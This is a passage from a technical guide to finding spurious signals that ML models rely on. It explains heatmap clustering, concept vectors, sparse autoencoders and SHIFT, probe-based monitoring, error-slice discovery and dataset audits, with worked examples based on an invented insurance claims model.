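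2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. It links each heatmap to the ones most like it. One common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The setting σ controls how quickly it falls.
4. It looks for groups among the linked heatmaps. If they fell into four completely separate groups, a matrix calculated from the links would have exactly four eigenvalues (numbers that describe its structure) equal to zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the software looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.
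5. A person looks at pictures from each group and works out what the model was responding to.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The horse pictures fell into four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it responded to a source tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and nobody had noticed it for almost a decade.

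The researchers had already seen the tag in heatmaps of single pictures, so this tested whether the grouping could find a known fault. The grouping also revealed a fault they had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. A deep network trained on the same photographs recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky.

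An insurer could use the same method on attributions for the claims model. It should start with flagged claims, since 1.8% of those use the template, compared with 0.2% of all claims. A sample of 5,000 flagged claims would include about 90 with the template, and their attributions would look much alike. If the software sorted the sample into eight groups, a person could read ten claims from each, 80 in total, and see the template in one group. But the software might merge so few template claims into a larger group. Delzer and Bender found that Spectral Relevance Analysis works poorly when groups differ greatly in size, which also limits its use for labelling cases before a correction.

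A heatmap shows where in a picture a model found its evidence, but not which signal it used when two are in the same place. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes experiments on two classifiers that detect eyeglasses with over 99% accuracy. The experiments changed one visual property of a generated face at a time, and an AI model judged whether each property that strongly affected the answer was relevant to the task. It judged 65% of these properties relevant for one classifier and 41% for the other. Many of the irrelevant ones concerned texture and lighting. Light falls on both the glasses and the face, so a heatmap that highlights the glasses does not show whether the classifier used the glasses or the lighting. Grouping heatmaps from the network's later layers can separate signals that overlap in the picture, but people can't easily read those heatmaps.

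Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) apply grouping to sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They look for kinds of sound that recur in the moments an audio classifier relied on, and have people check the list. In datasets they had assembled to contain known spurious correlations, this method revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. This is a favourable case because listeners can recognise laughter.

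*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test that replaces the human reader for signals people cannot perceive. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan when clinicians can't, and may use it as a shortcut when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The test compares the audited model with two others, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. Software divides the scans into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model over the whole test set. If the audited model's ranking follows the sex predictor's more closely than the balanced model can account for, the audited model may be using signs of sex. Achara and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The test also requires a specific attribute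 to check, records of that attribute for each patient, and two extra models.

### Tracking attributions over time

Operators can also track attributions from week to week. Lapuschkin and colleagues did something similar during training, with networks that were learning the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They saved 200 versions from each of six training runs and gave every version the same game frames. For each object on the screen they calculated

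relative relevance = (relevance on object / total relevance) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object that covers 2% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance scores 5. The ball became important first, then the paddle. After about 50 of the 200 rounds of training, relevance began to move to the edges of the brick wall, where the networks had learned to dig tunnels so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall.

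Because every version received the same frames, any change had to come from the network. An insurer that retrains its claims model can likewise run the old and new versions on the same few thousand claims. If the average contribution of one field doubles, someone should find out why before the new version goes into use.

Between retrainings the model stays the same, so a change in its average attributions must come from the claims. Tracking these averages is therefore a way to monitor the inputs, but only those the model uses. If the claims model used only 50 of its 200 fields, changes in the other 150 would raise no alarms. For photographs, the operator could track how much relevance falls near the edges without knowing what is there. Like any monitoring without labels, this misses a rise in errors when the correct answers change for the same inputs.

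### Whether people can find an unknown artefact

The horse and aeroplane examples are successes that researchers chose to publish, so they don't show how often explanations fail. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on models whose faults the researchers had created. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

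They tested whether each model relied on the artefact by adding it to pictures the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if this moved more than 85% of the pictures to the artefact's class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10% for every artefact and class. They then compared heatmaps using a visual similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

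- Known artefact: how closely a faulty model's heatmap matches one that highlights only the artefact. A high score is good.
- Unknown artefact: how closely the heatmaps of faulty and sound models match on pictures without the artefact. A high score is bad, because the faulty model gives itself away less.
- False alarm: how closely the two models' heatmaps match on pictures with the artefact. A high score is bad, because the sound model seems to rely on it too.

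The table shows the results for bone age.

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

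All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well when it was in the picture, but they largely missed the blur. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes back only positive signals, was best at highlighting the tag but also gave the most similar heatmaps for sound and faulty models. Every method had moderate false-alarm scores. Adebayo and colleagues also compared sound models' heatmaps of tagged pictures with the ideal heatmap of the tag, and the similarity was above 0.4 for every method and task. A sound model's heatmap can therefore highlight a tag that hardly affects the model's answers.

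The scores for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity, so the heatmaps of faulty and sound models differed. But an operator usually has one model and no sound version to compare it with. Two sound models may also produce different heatmaps, so a difference alone would not show that a model is faulty.

Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a property the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur even when the user tested for it. It raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. It pointed to the artefact only if the user started from a picture that contained it.

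A later method has the same requirement. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction to particular regions of the training pictures. In one experiment, some of the training pictures of dogs contained a small patch. When the researchers pasted the patch onto pictures of ships, the method traced the resulting mistakes to the patch, and did so more clearly when more of the dog pictures had contained it. The researchers had to know about the patch to choose those ship pictures.

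Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models with the help of heatmaps, concept scores, training pictures or no explanation at all. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who were not warned about artefacts did not clearly reject the faulty models, giving them a median of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Among those who were warned, only users of concept scores rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2, while the median with heatmaps was still 3. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and specialists might do better.

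### Signs of reliance that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. When they tested artificial heatmaps, ideal ones scored 0.991 on the unknown-artefact measure and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure barely distinguished the two.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart on explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is chance. The table gives the results for two collections of computer-drawn shapes.

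| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 80% | 83% | 72% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training pictures | 89% | 88% | 80% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| Concepts | 72% | 71% | 74% | 60% | 72% | 57% |

Every score was above chance. With heatmaps of 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even on pictures from other classes that did not contain the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

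This result is compatible with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found, because explanations can contain signs of a fault that people don't notice. But the classifier had learned from 140 models with known answers, half of which relied on the artefact it was built to detect. An operator with one model and no suspected artefact has no such examples. An operator who does suspect one could train 200 models to build the classifier, but it would take far less work to add the suspected signal to some inputs and see whether the predictions change. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

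### When an attribution justifies suspicion

An additive model computes its predictions directly from its curves, so a steep curve for the template proves that the model uses it. For any other model, an attribution is an estimate. It can highlight a field that the model ignores, such as the version number, or a tag that hardly affects a sound model's answers. It may also correctly identify where the evidence is without showing what information the model used from it.

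An attribution is most informative when the input contains the suspected signal and the attribution explains the answer that the signal makes more likely. Adebayo and colleagues recommend both conditions for confirming that a model relies on a visible signal that is already suspected. The suspicion is stronger if the signal appears in many cases and has its own field or a distinct place in the image. The claims model's template meets all of these conditions, while a blurred background has no field of its own and is easy to overlook.

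Lapuschkin and colleagues also checked the heatmaps by editing pictures. Cutting the source tag out of horse pictures made the older classifier much less confident but left the deep network's predictions almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

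## Inspecting features inside the network

A heatmap shows which parts of an input influenced a model's output, but not what information the model used from those parts. Operators who have a network's weights can look for that information in its internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. An internal feature is a pattern in those numbers that represents a property of the input.

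### Properties as directions

The activity of a layer with 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Many researchers assume that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in that space. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write the assumption as

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₚhₚ + residual

where x is the activity, each h is the direction for one property, and each α is the strength of that property in the current input. Most of the strengths are zero for any one input. Their signs can carry meaning, so that one direction leads towards "king" and its opposite towards "queen". The residual collects everything that the listed properties leave out.

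The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activity on examples without the property from the average on examples with it. Suppose a layer of the invented claims model has only two numbers, which average (6, 5) on claims with the template and (2, 2) on other claims. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). A new claim with activity (7, 4) scores 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.0. The averages of the two groups score 7.8 and 2.8, so the new claim looks like one with the template. A small classifier that predicts a property from internal activity in this way is called a linear probe.

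### Concept activation vectors

A probe can detect that a network represents the template, but the network may not use it to make predictions. Concept activation vectors also measure how the predictions respond to changes in that representation.

1. The operator collects examples with the concept and examples without it.
2. Software runs the network on both sets and records the activity of one layer.
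3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the examples with the concept.
4. For each input of interest, it calculates how fast the model's score would change if the activity moved slightly along v:

   sensitivity = (gradient of the score with respect to the activity) · v

5. It reports the share of inputs with a positive sensitivity, and compares that share with the results for vectors fitted to random sets of examples.

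If the gradient for one claim is (10, 5) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 8 + 3 = 11. The fraud score therefore rises by about 11 points per unit for small steps towards "template".

The choice of examples can skew the result. Half of the template claims are fraudulent, compared with 7% of all claims, so a separator fitted to random claims from each group might partly find the direction for fraud. The insurer could avoid this by using equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims in both sets. Even with good examples, a low sensitivity is weak evidence that the model ignores a concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that the method missed a blurred background that their faulty models relied on. When the method finds a spurious concept, builders can help correct the model by removing the activity along the same vector.

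The main limitation is that someone has to name the concept first. Sharma (2026) notes in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* that the relevant cues may be specific to one dataset or too numerous to list in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they mean. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active features out of many. In the basic version that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe,

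h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |hᵢ|

The first line turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths h, with ReLU setting negative numbers to zero. The second rebuilds the activity from those strengths, and each column of W_D is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, multiplied by λ. Suppose activating one more feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 3. That lowers the loss if λ is 1, because the added penalty is 2, but raises it if λ is 2, because the added penalty is 4. Researchers usually aim for 20 to 200 active features at a time. Sharma's autoencoder had 8,192 features for a layer of 768 numbers.

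The features are unlabeled. For a language model, another language model usually labels each feature by reading passages that strongly activate it and writing a short description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature and which were chosen at random. The judge's accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. For images, a person can look at the regions that activate the feature most.

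A name may fit only part of what a feature responds to. Sharma named one feature in an aircraft classifier after the rear landing gear, but it sometimes responded to engines too. All 50 of its strongest examples came from Boeing 737s, so "737" might have been as good a name. Features can also have arbitrary gaps. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of such words and miss the other 5% because more specific features respond to those instead. A property with two opposite values, such as male and female, usually takes up two features because ReLU rules out negative strengths, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

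The set of features an autoencoder learns also depends on chance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a finding that two training runs on the same data share only about 30% of their features, so an operator who finds no feature for the template in one autoencoder might find one in another. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that about 20% of the features in standard autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features never activate.

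### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

The best-known use of sparse autoencoders against spurious features is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it on a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse.

1. They trained the classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly.
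2. They estimated how much each internal feature mattered, by how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature were zero:

   effect = loss(feature set to 0) − loss(feature as it was)

Running the network again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects from gradients, which produced a list of 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words that it made more likely, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Some of these promoted words associated with women. They switched those 55 off by setting them to zero. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the features still off. They tested every version on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

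In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the answer predicted from gender alone. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
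| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no balanced data until the final test. Marks and colleagues also tried choosing the 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions in the balanced biographies. This gave the same average accuracy as human judgement but a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9%, so relying on human judgement lost little.

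According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), a later method needs fewer features than SHIFT on the biography task and finds them much faster, especially in large models. A person still has to pick out the features related to gender.

### Whether the biographies were too easy

The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the Bias in Bios task is too simple to test SHIFT. Gender shows up in the biographies mostly through words such as "she" and "Mr". Deleting those words from the biased biographies and training an ordinary classifier on the remaining text gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Most of SHIFT's gain also came from features for individual words. Switching off only the ten features closest to the input gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5%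 for all 55. The post proposes harder tests, such as separating flattery from correctness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

Deleting words works only if someone already suspects gender, but a list of features could reveal a signal nobody had thought of. The experiment gives limited evidence of this advantage because Marks and colleagues built the gender correlation into the data and then judged the features themselves. Someone who did not know what to expect might have found the 55 features harder to recognise.

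Gender was also present in nearly every biography, which made its features easy to find. The template appears on only 1.8% of the claims the claims model flags, so many routine features would have a larger average effect than a template feature. As with attributions, an operator should also rank features by their largest effect on any single claim.

### The benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen and colleagues turned the biography test into an automatic benchmark for comparing autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives its score as

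score = (ablated − base) / (oracle − base)

Here "base" is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, "ablated" is its accuracy after the features are switched off, and "oracle" is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means switching off the features closed the whole gap between base and oracle. The SHIFT results without retraining give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. With worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, the score would be 0.76.

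The benchmark replaces the human judge with software, which switches off a fixed number of the features most associated with the spurious property. Chanin ran the benchmark on a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. The average score was 0.17 with ten features off and 0.35 with 500 off. These scores are not directly comparable with 0.86 because the original SHIFT experiment used different data. They suggest, however, that automatic removal often fails to close most of the gap.

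Chanin also found that the benchmark ranks autoencoders unreliably. In artificial data with known features, an autoencoder built to be perfect scored below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. With ten features turned off, the correlation between score and true quality was 0.65, but it ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial data. With 500 turned off, it was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Chanin advises against using the benchmark. This criticism applies to choosing between autoencoders, so an operator correcting one model can still use the formula to measure how much of a gap a correction has closed, given enough labelled cases for a balanced test.

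### Features that detect a property but hardly affect the answer

A feature can be an excellent detector and still have little influence on the model's answers. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An autoencoder produced features that each responded to one name as the answer. Ten of them perfectly separated sentences where that name was the answer from sentences without the name, but a search for the name would have separated them equally well.

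Munigety then changed the sentences. When the features were used as yes-or-no alarms, false alarms rose from 1% on familiar sentences to 3% with new places and objects, and to 4% with a new sentence structure. The alarms still caught every sentence where the name was the answer. The effect of switching a feature off changed much more. On familiar sentences, it reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.89 raw score units, but with the new structure by only 0.42, although the features were still strongly active.

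Even on familiar sentences, the model was still right 98% of the time with 15 features switched off at once, so it must have had other ways to reach the answer. The autoencoder was also tuned to the names in its training data, and different features responded most strongly to new names. Both the model and the autoencoder were small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Sharma's aircraft classifier is a more extreme case. Sharma chose eight features with recognisable meanings, such as cockpits and cabin windows, and took the 50 image regions that activated each one most strongly. Switching off the feature changed none of the classifier's predictions. Blurring the region and its immediate surroundings changed 22% of them, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same size. The image regions that activated the features were therefore important to the predictions, but the features themselves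 were not essential.

The comparison somewhat favors blurring, because the larger blur covered up to nine of the picture's 49 regions and removed everything in them. Blurring the single region alone changed only 1.5% of predictions, but it still reduced the correct class's score by 0.48, compared with 0.10 for switching off the feature across the whole picture.

An operator who switches off one feature and sees no change cannot conclude that the model ignores the property, because the information may be spread over many features. SHIFT had its effect by switching off 55 features together.

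### Sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes

Several studies have found that simpler methods do as well as sparse autoencoders or better. In one that Chanin cites, probes trained on autoencoder features were less accurate than logistic regression on the network's raw activity. That held when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the data had shifted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related task. In another study that Chanin cites, random features matched trained ones on three common tests, one of which measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity.

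Zhu and colleagues offer contrary evidence. They changed the autoencoder so that a feature can have a negative strength, which lets one feature represent both male and female. They then used features to make two language models behave more safely, and compared the results with those from the difference-between-averages method. In four comparisons on a safety benchmark, the new autoencoder scored higher than that method once and lower three times, always within about a point. The older autoencoder designs trailed in all four. These experiments tested changes to a model's behaviour, so the result may not carry over to detecting a spurious signal.

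The probes in these comparisons learned from labelled examples of the concept. An insurer that already suspects the template and can collect a few hundred examples should therefore start with a plain probe, which also takes much less effort to build. A sparse autoencoder is worth the extra effort mainly when nobody suspects a particular feature.

### Whether single neurons are readable

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because they thought a network's neurons were unreadable. In 2024, Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them. They also used the balanced biographies to choose the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender predictions, then switched those neurons off. Accuracy on profession reached only 75.5% overall and 41.5% for the worst group.

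Two publications challenge this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

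The old and new findings may conflict less than they seem to. Marks and colleagues counted any single number in the network's activity as a neuron, including numbers that only carry information from one layer to the next, and some kinds of neuron may be easier to interpret than others. Also, many neurons can represent the same concept even if each responds to only one thing. If a hundred neurons each respond to some aspect of gender, switching off 55 of them would leave much of the signal in place.

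If individual neurons were readable, operators could inspect them without training an autoencoder, and two people inspecting the same model would be looking at the same units. Operators would still have to find the few neurons that matter among thousands and judge whether the network should be using them.

### Features and probes as live monitors

Once an operator has a direction for a property, software can measure the property on every prediction. This adds little computation because the network has already computed the activity. For each word or part of a word, a probe on one layer of GPT-2 small needs 768 multiplications, while the model needs roughly 124 million. Computing all 1,024 features of Munigety's autoencoder would add about 0.6% to the work. An operator can usually calculate one feature alone, but designs that keep only the strongest few features have to compute them all to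 compare them.

Suppose claims reach the insurer as scans and nobody records which template they use. (If somebody did, looking it up would be simpler and more accurate than any probe.) A probe that catches all 2,000 template claims a day and has a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 9,980 other claims, so only 17% of its flags would be right. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the highest that Munigety measured, only 5% would be right.

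| False-alarm rate | Claims flagged per day | Share on the template | Template errors in 500 reviews of flagged claims | Reviewers needed to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,980 | 17% | 42 | 250 |
| 4% | 41,920 | 5% | 12 | 870 |

The last column assumes ten minutes per claim and an eight-hour workday. At that rate, checking every flag is impractical. But even the worse monitor is useful for choosing which claims to sample, because 500 random reviews would find only 0.5 template errors on average.

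The operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the probe may then miss some template claims. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a probe that caught 80% of template claims would flag 1,600 of them and about 1,000 other claims. Setting such a threshold takes a large sample of claims known not to use the template. In a sample of 10,000, only ten would exceed the threshold, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the intended one. The operator also has to recheck the threshold when the claims change, since false alarms in Munigety's test tripled when only the places and objects were new.

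A live probe can also reveal drift in a signal that nobody records. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe would normally flag about 600 of every 50,000 claims. If the template's share of claims tripled, the probe would flag about 800, a rise of eight standard deviations, while the model's outputs would shift by only 2.4 standard deviations. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.4% would produce the same increase in flags, so someone would have to examine a few dozen flagged claims to tell which had happened.

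Whether a monitor is worth running depends on the cost of its mistakes. Munigety calculates the expected cost per prediction as

cost = p × (1 − TPR) × c_miss + (1 − p) × FPR × c_false

where p is the share of predictions that are wrong, TPR is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor catches, and FPR is its false-alarm rate. The other two terms are the costs of a missed error and of a false alarm. Munigety applies this to an imagined customer-service system in which 2% of drafts confuse two names, a missed error costs $50 and a needless review costs $0.42. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. With the best threshold, the monitor catches 99% of the cases it looks for, and the cost falls to $8.96.

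That saving depends on assumed costs. A more basic problem is that Munigety measured how well the features detect a particular name, whereas the system must detect when the model has chosen the wrong name. A feature for "Mary" is active whenever the model is about to answer "Mary", whether or not that answer is correct. To use the formula for a real system, an operator would have to collect a sample of the model's actual mistakes and count how many the monitor flags.

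## Testing whether the model depends on a suspected signal

Inspecting a model, its training examples, or the errors that reviewers have labelled can suggest signals that the model may rely on. To test a suspicion, an operator changes the signal in real inputs without changing the correct answer, and counts how many predictions change.

### Finding candidates in labelled errors

A model's mistake is often part of a wider pattern. Slice discovery means searching for groups of cases that share a description and that the model tends to get wrong.

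1. Software turns each reviewed case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists.
2. It sorts the wrong predictions into clusters of similar cases.
3. A person or a language model describes what the cases in each cluster have in common.
4. The operator finds every reviewed case that fits the description, including those the model got right, and calculates their error rate.

Without the last step, features look suspicious just because they are common. If 60% of an insurer's errors are on car claims and 60% of all claims are for cars, the model is no more likely to err on car claims than on others. Among the 10,000 claims labelled in 20 days of random review, the hypothetical claims model makes about 500 errors, ten of them on claims with the template. The template therefore appears in 2% of errors but only 0.2% of all claims.

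*GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional definition of an error slice as a group for which

average error in the group − average error overall > τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. For the template, the left side is 50 − 5 = 45 percentage points. The paper warns that such a cutoff is sensitive to noise, and instead measures how strongly each case fits a description. A real weakness should cause more errors as the fit gets stronger. If faint scans were the problem, for example, the error rate might be 2% in the clearest quarter of claims, then 4%, 6% and 8% in the faintest. A cluster that arose by chance would be unlikely to show such a steady rise.

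A search can produce more clusters than anyone has time to study. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks them by two properties: whether the model makes the same kind of mistake throughout the cluster, and how similar the cases are to one another. It measures the first with entropy, which for two kinds of mistake ranges from 0 bits when all are of one kind to 1 bit when they are evenly split. Of the claims model's 1,000 daily template errors, 900 are wrong flags and 100 are missed frauds, so their entropy is 0.47 bits. Its 50,000 errors overall are 80% wrong flags, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The template errors are only somewhat more uniform than the model's errors overall, so their rank would depend mostly on similarity. They would count as similar if the numbers from step 1 described the form's layout, but not if those numbers described only the accident.

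*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a person whether selected cases belong to a suspected slice, and choosing those cases to reduce the number of answers needed. But no method can cluster errors that reviewers have not found, and an insurer reviewing 500 cases a day would need several weeks of labels before a template cluster could form.

### Auditing the training data

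A builder who has the training data can look for suspicious signals before the model makes any errors. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, an auditing tool developed at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. The tool gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan.

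The first, utility, is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures how uncertain the label is, and H(Y | A) is the entropy that remains once the attribute A is known. Suppose 7% of the claims model's 100,000 training claims were fraudulent. The uncertainty about fraud is 0.366 bits per claim, and knowing whether a claim used the template reduces it to 0.295. The template's utility is the difference, 0.071 bits, or about a fifth of the original uncertainty, before G-AUDIT adjusts for the number of categories.

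Utility is an average over all cases, so it understates the importance of rare signals. If the template had appeared on 200 training claims instead of 2,000, with the same 95% fraud rate, its utility would have been 0.007 bits, but the model could still have learned to flag nearly every claim that used it.

The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the input. A model that sees only a photograph can't use the year it was taken unless the photograph contains some trace of the year. Detectability can mislead when the attribute and the label are related. If older patients had more malignant growths, a model could partly guess age by recognising malignancy. When the condition shapes the image like this, G-AUDIT trains a separate age predictor for each label, so that recognising the label doesn't help predict age.

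Drenkow and colleagues audited a collection of 25,331 skin images used to train models that separate malignant growths from benign ones. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
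| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions scored highest on the two measures combined. They have no medical meaning, but they can reveal which camera or clinic an image came from. Although the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, a network could still predict the original dimensions. In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described a model that relied on such a signal. It had learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant growths, and it produced 40% more false positives when an image showed markings.

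An audit can also find signals that nobody would think to list. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes recorded that a measurement was missing. Hospitals can differ in which tests they order, so a missing result may identify the hospital.

To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully visible mark to the data and varied how closely it matched the label. They trained models on this data and tested them on cases where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. When the mark was as informative about the label as the real attributes of the skin images, the models' score for ranking malignant growths above benign ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since a real attribute is usually harder to detect and its link with the label rarely reverses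 completely. An earlier version of the tool, described in *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified nearly imperceptible marks in tests with inserted artefacts and hundreds of trained models.

G-AUDIT can only score attributes that somebody recorded. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for images and sound recordings that doesn't need such records. A network is trained to compress each example into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Software picks out the numbers that best predict the label, and a person watches how a rebuilt image changes as one of them rises or falls. In all six datasets tested, at least one of the three most predictive numbers captured a spurious signal. Most of these signals were already known, but the method revealed a new one in photographs of lemons, where the bad fruit tended to appear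 in close-up. A single number can mix two properties. In chest X-rays, one number changed both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs, so a person had to judge which was spurious.

Neither method can distinguish a spurious signal from a useful medical sign, because both would score highly. The methods also can't show that a particular model uses the signal.

### Why large searches produce false finds

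Some groups in a search of thousands will have high error rates by chance, even if the model has no particular weakness. Suppose the insurer sorts its 10,000 labelled claims into 2,000 overlapping groups of 20, and the model's true error rate is 5% in every group. Each group will contain one error on average, but about 32 groups (1.6%) will contain at least four, an apparent error rate of 20% or more.

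One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds among all the finds that the operator keeps. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The operator calculates a p-value for each of m groups, which is the chance of seeing at least that many errors if the group were no worse than average. After ranking the p-values from smallest to largest, the operator finds the largest rank k for which

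k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × α / m

and keeps the first k groups. Here α is the share of false finds that the operator will tolerate on average. With 2,000 groups and α at 5%, the top of the list might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the template) | 0.00000001 | 0.000025 |
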